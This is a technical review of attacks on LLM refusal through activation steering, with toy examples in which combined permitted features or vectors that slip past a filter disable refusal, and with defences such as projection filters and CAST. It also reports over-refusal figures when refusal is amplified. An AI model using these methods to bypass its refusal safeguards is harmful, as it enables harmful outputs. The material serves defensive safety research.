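Two features can each pass a test that their sum would fail. In the earlier toy model, the refusal direction is (1, 0, 0) and the model refuses if the first number in its activation is greater than 2. Suppose the provider blocks any feature whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction is below −0.7. The features (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.6, −0.8, 0) both have a similarity of −0.6, so they stay in the catalogue, although their sum has a similarity of −1. The provider lets users add up to 2 units of each. If a harmful request produces the activation (4, 1, 2), adding 2 units of either feature lowers the first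 number only to 2.8 and the model still refuses, but adding 2 units of both lowers it to 1.6 and the model doesn't refuse.

| Edit | Amount added | Result | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units of the first feature | (−1.2, 1.6, 0) | (2.8, 2.6, 2) | Yes |
| 2 units of the second feature | (−1.2, −1.6, 0) | (2.8, −0.6, 2) | Yes |
| 2 units of both | (−2.4, 0, 0) | (1.6, 1, 2) | No |

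The features' effects on the first number add up, while their effects on the second cancel out. The combined edit therefore points opposite to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −1, even though the user followed every rule.

Real features can add up in a similar way. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* averaged the directions of several refusal features, and the result steered models toward refusal much as an ordinary refusal direction does. The experiment made models refuse more, but it shows that a few catalogue features can recreate a direction that the catalogue doesn't list.

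The provider should therefore check the total edit. In the toy model, it could reject any edit that removes more than 1.5 units of refusal. Editing either feature alone removes 1.2 units and would pass, but editing both removes 2.4 and would fail. With feature clamping, the provider has to repeat this calculation for every token, because the amount added depends on each feature's current value. If users can edit several layers, adding up the vectors isn't enough, because the layers in between transform the first edit before the second is applied.

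A projection filter would remove the forbidden part of the edit instead of rejecting all of it. But either kind of check protects only the directions the provider has identified, so it could miss a feature such as "Portuguese" that weakens refusal in some other way.

### A short list of permitted features

A provider can offer only a few features that it has tested thoroughly, instead of blocking dangerous ones. Anthropic's Beta Steering API offered only some of Claude's features, but the application form did not explain how the company chose them.

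A short list of features makes it practical to test combinations. Suppose a provider offers 20 features at five fixed strengths each and lets users combine up to three. That gives 147,350 possible edits. Testing each edit on 100 requests would take about 14.7 million answers and cost about $74,000 at half a cent per answer. The fixed strengths matter because a slider would let users choose values the provider hadn't tested.

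Some useful features might be safe to leave unblocked. Anthropic found that turning up features for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives tended to lower Claude 3 Sonnet's scores for nine kinds of social bias, with little loss of general ability. But those experiments didn't measure refusal, and a feature with an appealing name can still be unsafe. When Li and colleagues steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model toward "self-awareness", the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 4% to 42%.

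### Limits on strength and sign

A provider could also let users steer many features but limit how strongly they can do so. Anthropic found a range of strengths in which none of its 29 features did much damage to Claude's general knowledge. Staying within such a range may not protect refusal, because a model can lose some of its refusals before it loses much general ability, as Llama did at the strength Korznikov and colleagues used for their main tests.

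Lower limits on steering strength seem to help. In a test with one harmful request, 1% of the features made Llama comply at the higher strength, but only 0.2% did when the researchers steered a third less strongly. These are only about ten and two features out of 1,000, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

If the limit is too low, though, steering stops being useful. When Goodfire made Llama 3.3 70B talk like a pirate, a strength of 0.4 produced only hints of pirate speech, and the style changed fully at around 0.5. A limit of 0.3 would have made this feature almost useless. As the strength increased further, the model's facts became less accurate. These studies measured strength on different scales, so they don't show whether one limit could preserve both useful steering and refusal.

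A provider could also let users turn features up but not down. This would stop them from directly suppressing refusal features or the features that recognize harm. But it wouldn't stop them from turning up a feature that weakens refusal, as happened in Korznikov and colleagues' tests and with Claude's scam-email feature. The toy example also breaks refusal using only positive amounts.

The rule makes more sense for refusal features themselves, because it would let users make the model more cautious but not less. However, the added caution would have drawbacks for those users.

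### The cost of turning refusal up

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues amplified a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They measured refusals on WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless requests that includes jailbreak attempts, and tested the model's general knowledge and mathematics.

| Measure | No steering | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
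|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General-knowledge score | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics score | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Moderate steering prevented many harmful answers, but it also made the model refuse about two in five harmless requests. Strong steering cut its mathematics score by more than half. The researchers found no refusals on the knowledge or mathematics questions. The model instead gave more wrong answers, and on multiple-choice questions it picked option C far more often than the others.

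The damage doesn't seem specific to refusal. Turning up a philosophy feature sometimes hurt the scores even more, and in one answer the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Amplifying refusal in Llama 3.1 8B also made it refuse more harmful requests but weakened its general abilities.

Gentler steering looked more promising. When O'Brien and colleagues slightly amplified two refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, the success rate of an automated jailbreak method fell from about 54% to 13%. The model's general-knowledge score fell by only 3 points, and its mathematics score rose by 2. But the researchers had designed the jailbreaks for the unsteered model, so an attacker who could test jailbreaks on the steered model might succeed more often.

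Given these results, it is risky for a provider to amplify refusal on every request to offset the damage from users' other edits. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a text classifier is unsure whether a request is harmful.

### What safety researchers would lose

A blocklist removes access to many of the features that safety researchers most want to study. For example, a blocklist or a ban on turning features down would have prevented outsiders from running Goel and colleagues' experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku's "refuse and redirect" feature. Goodfire worked with Haize Labs, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, to show how steering can expose a model's vulnerabilities.

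A short list of permitted features would restrict research even more, because researchers could explore only the features the provider had chosen. Anthropic considered its sample of 29 features too small to support conclusions about the millions it hadn't tested. Limits on edit strength would leave researchers more choice, but they would rule out studies of how strong edits damage a model. A check on the total edit would probably interfere least with research on subjects such as tone or bias, while still blocking many experiments on refusal.

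Some research involves reading features without changing them. Yeo and colleagues trained a classifier on refusal features to distinguish plainly worded harmful requests from disguised ones that had got past the model's refusal. It was right 86% of the time in Gemma and 75% in Llama, compared with 68% and 51% for a classifier that read the whole activation. A provider could support this research by letting researchers read blocked features but not steer them, although the same readings might help an attacker find other features that weaken refusal.

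Safety researchers could still request the full set of features from Goodfire, which reviewed each request. An exception like this lets research on refusal continue, but only for people the provider has time to review and is willing to approve.

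## Can a provider filter the user's edit instead?

If users upload their own vectors, the provider has no list of features to block, but it can still alter an edit before applying it. A projection filter removes the part of an edit that lies along protected directions, such as the refusal direction, and keeps the rest. The calculation uses only the edit and the protected directions, so the provider doesn't need to label the edit or guess the user's purpose. In Llama 3.1 8B, filtering an edit against one direction takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 16 billion to generate one token.

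### How the filter works

Suppose a provider wants to protect the unit vector r, and a user submits the vector v. The filtered vector v′ should contain none of r but otherwise stay as close to v as possible, so the provider subtracts some multiple of r:

v′ = v − c·r

The amount of r left in v′ is r·v − c. For this to be zero, c must equal r·v, which gives:

v′ = v − r(r·v)

This is the formula for directional ablation, applied to the user's edit instead of the model's activation. To protect several directions, the provider makes them the columns of a matrix R:

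v′ = v − RRᵀv

Rᵀv lists how much of each protected direction the edit contains. Multiplying by R turns the list back into a vector, which the filter subtracts from the edit.

The formula works only if the protected directions are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Suppose a provider protects (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), which overlap, and a user submits (−0.6, 0.8, 0). The edit has a component of −0.6 along the first direction and 0.28 along the second. Subtracting both leaves about (−0.17, 0.58, 0), which still points partly against (1, 0, 0). *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* uses a more general formula when it ablates several directions together. It replaces RRᵀ with R(RᵀR)⁺Rᵀ, where ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, a kind of matrix division that corrects for the overlap. In the example, this leaves (0, 0, 0), because the two protected directions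 together cover every change to the first two numbers.

### One filter for addition, ablation and clamping

The provider can use the same filter for all three kinds of edit if it applies the filter to the whole change in the activation. If h is the activation before the edit and h′ is the activation after it, the change is δ = h′ − h. The provider filters δ and adds the result to h:

h″ = h + δ − RRᵀδ

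In each kind of edit, the change is a number multiplied by a vector, so filtering the change has the same effect as filtering the vector.

| Edit | Change in the activation | Change after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Add a × v | a·v | a·v′ |
| Ablate the unit vector u | −(u·h)·u | −(u·h)·u′ |
| Clamp a feature with direction d to c | (c − f(h))·d | (c − f(h))·d′ |

If a user tries to ablate the refusal direction itself, u equals r, so u′ is zero and the edit does nothing. The filter also handles features that are harmless separately but dangerous together. In the previous section's toy example, two permitted features added up to (−2.4, 0, 0), and filtering that total against (1, 0, 0) gives the zero vector.

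The filter comes with an exact guarantee. Because the columns of R are unit vectors at right angles, RᵀR is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The filtered activation therefore satisfies:

Rᵀh″ = Rᵀh + Rᵀδ − RᵀRRᵀδ = Rᵀh

In other words, the activation contains exactly as much of each protected direction after the edit as before it.

The provider must filter the user's change to the activation, not the edited activation itself. Removing the refusal direction from the whole activation would also remove the model's own refusal signal, which is what an attacker wants.

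The guarantee applies only at the layer where the edit happens. If a user edits two layers, the activation that reaches the second layer already reflects the first edit. If the first edit weakened refusal, filtering the second edit preserves only the refusal that remains.

A provider could also make the filter one-sided, so that it removes changes that reduce refusal but allows changes that increase it.

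### When a later layer undoes the protection

The earlier toy model refuses if the first number in the activation is greater than 2. Adding 5 × (−0.6, 0.8, 0) to a harmful request's activation, (4, 1, 2), ended the refusal. Filtering out the vector's component along r = (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 0.8, 0). Adding 5 times that gives (4, 5, 2), and the model still refuses.

Now suppose a later layer triggers a refusal only if the first number minus 0.6 times the second is greater than 2.

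| Edit | Activation | First number − 0.6 × second | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1, 2) | 3.4 | Yes |
| Unfiltered | (1, 5, 2) | −2 | No |
| Filtered against (1, 0, 0) | (4, 5, 2) | 1 | No |

The filter kept the first number at 4, but the later layer also uses the second number, which the user could still raise. To preserve refusal, the provider would have to filter the user's vector against the combination that the later layer uses. That combination corresponds to the direction (1, −0.6, 0), or about (0.86, −0.51, 0) when scaled to length 1. Filtering leaves about (0.19, 0.32, 0). Adding 5 times that gives (4.97, 2.62, 2), and the refusal score stays at 3.4.

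But this protection makes steering less useful. If the second number stands for formality, the user asked for 4 more units and got about 1.6. In a real model, the provider also has to find out which combination of numbers the later layers use. That combination can change from one request to the next, because those layers do more than add and subtract.

Behavioral tests might not identify the right direction to protect. In the toy model with the later layer, adding (1, 0, 0) makes refusal more likely and subtracting it makes refusal less likely, so it passes the usual tests for a refusal direction. The perpendicular direction (0, −1, 0) also passes them. If a filter protects only one of these directions, the user can still edit along the other.

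*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a more general version of this argument. A small edit v changes the model's scores for possible next tokens by roughly Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how those scores respond to each number in the activation. If the later layers don't respond to some vector n, then Jn = 0, and v + n has the same effect as v. Many different vectors can therefore produce the same behavior.

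They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Adding a random vector at right angles to the original barely changed the measured trait. Vectors computed by two different methods also had similar effects, although their cosine similarity ranged only from −0.54 to 0.32.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the mathematics. Two vectors can score alike because they work equally well or because neither does much. The second explanation seems plausible for the pair with a similarity of −0.54, since those vectors point in largely opposite directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath also didn't test refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* did, and found that three ways of computing refusal directions all gave reliable control in a small Qwen model, and two of them did in Llama 3.1 8B.

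### Removing the standard refusal direction

Li and colleagues tested the simplest projection filter in their audit of behavior vectors. They removed the standard refusal direction from each vector before adding it to the model, then measured how much steering still changed the attack success rate.

The filter usually removed 15% to 25% of steering's effect. With one jailbreak template, for example, steering changed the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's attack success rate by an average of 20.6 percentage points before filtering and 17.4 points after. In the smallest Qwen model, the average reduction was only 11%. These averages include vectors that made the models safer, so the filter reduced some protective effects as well as harmful ones.

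The result can be consistent with Li and colleagues' earlier finding that overlap with the refusal direction accounted for most of the variation between vectors, because a direction can predict damage without causing most of it. Suppose one-fifth of the damage comes through the standard refusal direction and four-fifths through another direction, and each vector points equally against both. Overlap with the standard direction would then predict the damage perfectly, but removing that direction would prevent only a fifth of it.

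Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining damage. Refusal may depend on more than one direction, as research on concept cones suggests, or later layers may turn the filtered edit back into a change along the refusal direction. A provider could address the first problem by protecting more directions at the edited layer. The second is harder to fix because it depends on the rest of the model's computation.

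### CAST: finding what to remove from each vector

In August 2026, Li and Kasneci introduced Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering (CAST). The method searches for a direction to remove from a particular steering vector, rather than starting with a known refusal direction. The removal is meant to make the vector safer without spoiling its intended effect. CAST then rescales the filtered vector to its original length.

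The search has three objectives:

- On harmful requests, the steered model should be at least as likely to begin a refusal as the unsteered model.
- On prompts that bring out the intended behavior, the filtered vector should have nearly the same effect as the original.
- On harmless requests, the steered model should be no more likely to refuse than the unsteered model.

CAST treats the first objective as the goal and the other two as limits. If S is the loss of refusal on harmful requests, E is the change in the intended effect and F is the increase in refusal on harmless requests, the search looks for the direction r that solves:

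minimize S(r), subject to E(r) ≤ ε and F(r) ≤ 0

The small number ε sets how much of the intended effect the provider is willing to lose. During the search, the penalty for exceeding a limit grows until the vector stays within that limit. S can also fall below zero, so CAST can make a steered model refuse more harmful requests than the unsteered one.

#### Effect on safety

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on three models. They used seven attack settings: plain requests, three fixed jailbreak templates and three automated methods for writing jailbreaks. CAST's search used the plain requests and templates but not the automated methods. The table gives the average attack success rate across the three behaviors and seven settings, with the highest rate for any single combination in brackets.

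| Condition | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| CAST | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid 45% of the average damage in the larger Qwen model, but only about 15% in the other two. CAST brought all three models close to their unsteered rates or below them. The search used only the first few words of an answer, but the final test used a judge that scored whole answers for harmful content, so CAST's improvement didn't come just from adding apologies.

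CAST also worked against automated methods that its search hadn't used. The strongest steering tested raised the success rate of one of these methods against the larger Qwen model by 47.7 points. After CAST, the increase was 1.4 points.

Some damage remained after filtering in the worst cases. Under the strongest corrigibility steering, the original vector raised Llama's harmful compliance rate on plain requests by 43.7 points, and the filtered vector raised it by 7.1. Under one jailbreak template, the increases were 47.2 and 12.5 points. This steering was three times as strong as what CAST used in its search, so a provider should test a corrected vector at the highest strength it plans to allow.

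#### Effect on usefulness

CAST preserved most of the intended behavior. Li and Kasneci used an automatic judge to score how strongly each answer showed it. The filtered vectors had about 105% of the original effect in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen 14B. The figure was about 75% when they steered Qwen 14B toward the behaviors rather than away from them.

The false refusal rate changed little on ordinary requests. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, CAST's false refusal rate was at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's. General knowledge and mathematics scores mostly stayed within a few points of those with the original vectors, though one instruction-following score fell by 5.2 points.

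The limits on side effects were essential. When Li and Kasneci removed both limits while correcting Llama's corrigibility vector, the attack success rate fell slightly below the unsteered rate, but the false refusal rate rose by 50 percentage points and the steering stopped producing the intended behavior. A provider that optimized a filter only for safety could easily produce a model that refuses about half of these harmless requests.

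Loosening the limit on the intended effect helped little. For Qwen 14B's power-seeking vector, it lowered the attack success rate by another 1.3 points but cut the retained effect by more than half.

#### Why one direction was enough

Li and Kasneci also tested whether CAST would work better if it removed 2, 4 or 8 directions instead of 1. The table shows the results for Qwen 7B's power-seeking vector, compared with no steering. The judge scored the behavior from 0 to 10.

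| Directions removed | Change in attack success rate | Change in behavior score | Change in false refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.9 points | +1.10 | +0.2 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | +1.11 | +0.4 points |
| 2 | −8.7 points | +0.49 | +1.0 point |
| 4 | −6.8 points | +0.96 | +0.6 points |
| 8 | −6.0 points | +0.95 | +0.4 points |

Removing two directions lowered the attack success rate slightly more but eliminated over half of the intended effect. Removing one direction gave the best safety result for a vector that made answers shorter. Li and Kasneci concluded that removing more directions had no meaningful benefit and could remove useful parts of the vector.

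For any single vector, removing several directions always has the same result as removing one suitably chosen direction. Suppose a provider removes the first two numbers from (−3, −4, 5), leaving (0, 0, 5). Removing only the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) would give the same result, because the vector's first two numbers lie entirely along it. The extra directions therefore gave CAST no new options, and the differences in the table must come from where each search stopped. A provider may still need to protect more than one direction across all its users, because the suitable direction depends on the vector.

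A filter that removes a single direction can correct one vector completely and miss the next. If another user submits (−4, 3, 5), removing the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) changes nothing, because the vector has no component along it. Even setting the first two numbers to zero leaves (0, 0, 5).

#### Could one correction work for every user?

CAST needs a separate search for each vector. In Li and Kasneci's experiments, each search took about 90 minutes on one graphics processor for the smaller models and 120 minutes for the larger one. A service that received 1,000 new vectors a day would need more than 60 processors running constantly, even for a small model. A large company might be able to afford that, but users would have to wait for each correction.

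The search also requires examples of the behavior the user wants to keep. Li and Kasneci had 800 or 900 prompts for each main behavior. A user who uploads an unlabelled vector may not provide any examples. These requirements make CAST better suited to a small catalogue, where the provider knows what each vector is for and can correct it in advance.

Li and Kasneci ran one test of a shared correction. The directions that CAST found for the three behaviors were related but not identical, with cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. They averaged the three directions for Qwen 7B and removed the average from a new vector for sycophancy. The uncorrected sycophancy vector raised the average attack success rate by 10.6 points, and the shared correction reduced that increase to 4.7 points. A correction fitted to the sycophancy vector lowered the rate to 5.5 points below that of the unsteered model.

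The shared correction thus prevented a little over half of the damage. For a provider that accepts any vector, this result is more relevant than CAST's main results, because the filter has to work on new vectors. But the test covered only one new vector on one model.

### Careless users and hostile users

A filter that repairs ordinary vectors could protect the application of a user who wants something harmless, such as a more concise answer, but accidentally submits a vector that weakens refusal. The same filter could still fail to stop a user who deliberately chooses vectors that make the model stop refusing.

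CAST's results are good evidence that a provider can repair ordinary vectors. Its tests included jailbreak attempts, but the attackers could change only the text of their requests, while the researchers chose the steering vectors. A user with access to a steering interface could also change the vector in response to the filter.

CAST's second objective is to preserve a vector's intended effect, but a hostile user's vector is intended to disable refusal. Before using CAST, the provider would therefore have to decide which effects are legitimate and should be preserved.

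Even users who choose vectors at random would mostly get past a narrow filter. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, removing one direction typically shortens a random vector by only about 0.01%, and removing 40 directions shortens it by about 0.5%. Korznikov and colleagues showed that random vectors can weaken refusal. They didn't test a filter, but one that barely changes these vectors probably wouldn't prevent much of that effect. The provider would also need to limit the length of each edit, because a projection filter doesn't limit edits at right angles to the protected directions.

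Wollschläger and colleagues come closest to testing a hostile user. They found some refusal directions at right angles to the standard one, so a filter that protected only the standard direction would have left edits along those directions unchanged.

Even the directions that passed the stricter test of independence disabled refusal much more often than random vectors did. But the success rate fell as the search had more directions to avoid, which is somewhat encouraging for a provider that protects many directions. The model may have only a limited number of independent ways to control refusal, or the extra conditions may just have made the search harder.

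Wollschläger and colleagues had the models' weights, which helped them find these directions, so customers of a hosted closed model would have a harder time. No public study appears to have measured how much harder, or to have tested a projection filter on a hosted model against users trying to defeat it. The existing evidence shows that protecting one direction isn't secure, but it doesn't show how well a broad filter would work against customers without the weights.

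A written instruction might not make up for a weak filter. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* found that ablating one direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests even when the prompt included an instruction to decline them. An instruction to refuse every request was much harder to override, but a model that followed it would be useless.

The provider could also steer the model back toward refusal after applying the user's edit. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, use projection to do something similar against jailbreaks. Their method calculates a different steering vector for each activation, which pushes harmful requests toward refusal and barely affects harmless ones. This could complement a filter, but they designed it to defend against users who can change only their prompts. A user's edit might make a harmful request's activation resemble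 a harmless one's, and the method would then steer it only slightly toward refusal or not at all.

A stricter option is to reverse the filter. Instead of removing protected directions and allowing everything else, the provider could keep only the part of an edit that lies along approved directions. If the columns of A are approved unit vectors at right angles to one another, the filtered vector is:

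v′ = AAᵀv

If a model has 4,096 numbers per activation, protecting 5 directions leaves users 4,091 dimensions to edit, while approving only 20 directions leaves them 20. The provider could search that smaller space much more thoroughly for combinations that weaken refusal, especially if it also limited their strength. Users could still upload any vector, but the filter would remove whatever part of it fell outside the approved space, which might be all of it.

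## What do embedding-space and latent-space attacks reveal about how fragile refusal is?

Researchers have to search for harmful edits to find out how much damage the worst possible one could do, because tests of ordinary steering vectors don't show this. They run these searches on open models, where they can read and change everything inside the model.

An embedding-space attack changes the vectors that represent the input tokens before they reach the first layer. A latent-space attack changes activations further inside the model. Both leave the weights unchanged and usually adjust the numbers to make a compliant answer more likely or a refusal less likely. These attacks are useful measurements because they show how much has to change inside a model before it stops refusing. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025)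 compares such tests to designing a building to withstand several times its expected load.

### Why searching over numbers is more powerful than searching over words

An embedding-space attack can give the model any input vector, including ones that lie between token vectors, while a user who can only type is limited to the vectors of a fixed list of tokens.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four words, with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). It stops refusing if the user adds a vector whose two numbers sum to more than 1.3. No word's numbers sum to more than 1, so adding a word doesn't stop the refusal. The vector (0.7, 0.7) is slightly shorter than any of the word vectors, but its numbers sum to 1.4, so the model answers when it is added.

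*Prefix-Tuning* (2021), a paper on adapting models to new tasks without changing their weights, makes the same argument more generally. The vectors for real words are among all the vectors a search could choose, so the best vectors overall must work at least as well as the best words. In the paper's experiments, choosing vectors at every layer worked much better than choosing them only at the input.

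A search over numbers can also make full use of gradients. A gradient measures how a tiny change in each number would affect the goal, so one calculation on an activation with 4,096 numbers shows which way to move all of them. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and replacing one with another jumps to a different vector, where the gradient may no longer be accurate. Trying every combination is also impossible, since there are far more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. In Che and colleagues' tests, a leading method that used gradients to choose words needed about 4 to 21 times as many passes through the model as the embedding-space or latent-space attack.

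Even input vectors that can take any value are limited in how they can change a model's behavior. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a model trained to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias. No input vectors could make it predict optimally when each coin had one of two known biases. Changing a model's weights allows more flexibility.

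### Five kinds of access, from weakest to strongest

| Access | What the user can choose | Can the user calculate gradients? |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The words of the request | No |
| Feature catalogue | Also the strength of listed features | No |
| Free steering vectors | Also any vector, usually the same one for every token | No |
| Optimised latent changes | Also a different change for each request and token | Yes |
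| Weight changes | Also the weights themselves | Yes |

A user can always leave the extra controls at zero, so each kind of access includes the ones above it in the table. The best possible attack can't get weaker further down. If a text attack breaks a model's refusal, every stronger kind of access can break it too, and no steering vector could break refusal if no latent change could.

A successful latent-space attack shows that a harmful change exists, but a steering user might have no way to find it or make it. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety, because researchers may not have found the strongest attack possible. Suppose a text search breaks 20% of refusals and a latent search breaks 90%. A steering user's strongest possible attack would break at least 20% and probably less than 90%, though it could break more if the latent search missed something.

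A result obtained with gradients can overstate what a steering user would achieve. Customers of a hosted closed model can't calculate gradients because they don't have the weights. Researchers can also fit a separate change to each request and choose the most vulnerable layer, while a steering interface may fix the layer and apply one vector to every token. The provider may also run text classifiers. A steering user could make up some of the difference by trying many edits, but none of the studies below measured how much.

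### An early result from 2024

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) ran embedding-space attacks on four open models with about 7 billion weights each, including Llama 2. They fitted a separate embedding change for each harmful request. The attack succeeded on at least 99.4% of requests for every model when they counted a success if any attempt during the search worked. When they counted only the first answer that opened compliantly, Llama 2's rate was as low as 68.5%.

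They also fitted one shared change to a quarter of the requests and tested it on the rest. It succeeded on 93.6% of them, compared with 88.8% for a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to remove its safety training. This was strong evidence that a model could lose most of its refusals without changes to its weights. The exact rates mean less today because the models are old and they judged success by looking for refusal phrases.

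The same study attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The original model answered 34.5% of 55 questions correctly, the retrained one answered 3.6%, and the attack raised the score to 30.9%. That suggests the training had mostly hidden the knowledge instead of erasing it. But asking each question 100 times, with more randomness and no attack, also produced at least one correct answer to 27.8% of the questions. Combining the two methods gave 38.2%, more than the original model scored with one try per question. Part of the attack's apparent strength may therefore come from making many attempts.

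### Random and optimised changes to activations

*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models with up to 70 billion weights. For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers changed the activations at one layer while the model wrote its answer. They repeated this for each layer, producing 43,200 answers in total. Some changes were random, and others used gradients.

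The table shows the harmful compliance rate for two chat models. "Weakest layer" is the rate at the most vulnerable layer, and "any layer" counts a request if the attack worked at at least one layer.

| Model | Random, weakest layer | Random, any layer | Gradient, weakest layer | Gradient, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45% | 89% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 96% | 82% | 99% |

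Changes found with gradients had double the success rate of random changes at Llama's weakest layer. Some of that difference may be luck, because three draws of random changes gave Llama rates of 42%, 56% and 65%. The random results are closer to what a steering user could achieve without the weights, and they are still high. The "any layer" figures are less relevant to a provider whose interface allows edits at only one layer.

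With each token, the edited model's predictions also moved further from the unedited model's, and longer answers were more likely to become harmful. A provider that checked only the first few words of each answer could therefore underestimate the risk.

Gu and colleagues conclude that safety training changes a model's outputs without making its internal computation stable. The results fit that explanation, but they don't show that refusal is especially fragile, because the researchers didn't test whether the same edits also damaged the models' arithmetic or general knowledge. If so, refusal might have been one of many abilities the edits disrupted.

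### Do internal attacks predict text attacks?

A provider can't test its model against text attacks that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues asked whether attacks on a model's internals could be used as a substitute. They compared five text attacks with six tampering attacks, which change a model's activations or weights. The six were an embedding-space attack, a latent-space attack, pruning (deleting the least important weights) and three kinds of fine-tuning, one of which used only harmless text.

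Most of their evidence comes from unlearning, or training a model to forget something. They gave a multiple-choice test to 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had been trained to forget hazardous biology. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would score about 25%. One of the best unlearning methods cut the score to 26%. The strongest text attack raised it only to 28%, but the strongest tampering attack raised it to 66%. A developer who ran only the text attacks would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

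An optimised change can distort this kind of test by pushing the model toward a particular answer whether or not the model knows it. To prevent that, Che and colleagues required each attack to use one change that worked across many questions. Such a change can't encode the right answers to unseen questions, so a higher score is better evidence that the model still has the knowledge.

The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. In a harder test, it matched or beat a private text attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what unknown text attacks might achieve, though the estimate could still be too low.

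Models that were vulnerable to embedding-space and latent-space attacks also tended to be vulnerable to the five text attacks. The relationship was weaker for the institute's private attack, where only pruning and harmless fine-tuning were still clearly predictive. Adding tampering results to text results modestly improved predictions of the worst text attack, raising the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

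There is less evidence on refusal. Che and colleagues ran the same 11 attacks on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five text attacks on all eight models trained to refuse. But with only nine models, they found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of the text attacks. The success of tampering attacks correlated well with that of a private Haize Labs attack that spreads a request over several messages, but tampering attacks were not generally stronger.

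The best-supported upper estimate comes from changing weights, which is more power than a steering user has. A provider could use it to plan for the worst case, but it would poorly predict what customers with a feature catalogue would do.

### How much depends on tuning the attack

Two studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same model if the researchers in one try harder to break it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make such comparisons fair in *TAMPERBENCH* by running the same nine attacks on 21 open models. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model and one is an embedding-space attack. They tried 40 configurations of each fine-tuning attack on each model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10% of its original value.

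At least one attack worked well on every model. On Souly and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, every model's highest score was above 0.74, even for the five models trained with extra defenses. The few larger models tested were no more resistant. After one kind of fine-tuning, the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion.

In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the embedding-space attack did comparatively little harm to models with 7 or 8 billion weights. However, they ran it in only one configuration, because each run took seven or eight times the computing resources of a fine-tuning run. The comparison is between one attempt and the best of 40, so it neither shows that embedding-space attacks are weak nor contradicts Schwinn and colleagues.

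Tuning can also change how effective a defense appears. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one defense against a deliberately limited fine-tuning attack, it cut the harm score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Every defended model in that comparison scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength attack. A provider that reports a low harm score for its steering interface should therefore say how many edits it tried and how it chose them.

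### How to read a fragility score

The size of the edit matters a great deal. Gu and colleagues' 41% for random changes to Llama 3.1 8B is far above the 4.6% that Korznikov and colleagues found with steering mild enough to spare general knowledge. The studies used different requests and judges, and the 41% is for the weakest layer, but the size of the edits may explain much of the gap. Gu and colleagues scaled each edit to have the same average and spread as the activation it changed, which makes it just as long as that activation, though they describe their edits as small.

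For example, suppose a toy activation is (4, −4, 2, −2) and the edit is (−2, 2, 4, −4), which has the same average and spread. Adding them gives (2, −2, 6, −6), which points 45 degrees away from the original activation. If a provider limits edits to a tenth of the activation's length, a test with edits this large is weak evidence about its service. Schwinn and colleagues did not limit the size of their changes, but Che and colleagues did. The most useful result for a provider would be a curve showing how the harmful compliance rate rises with edit size.

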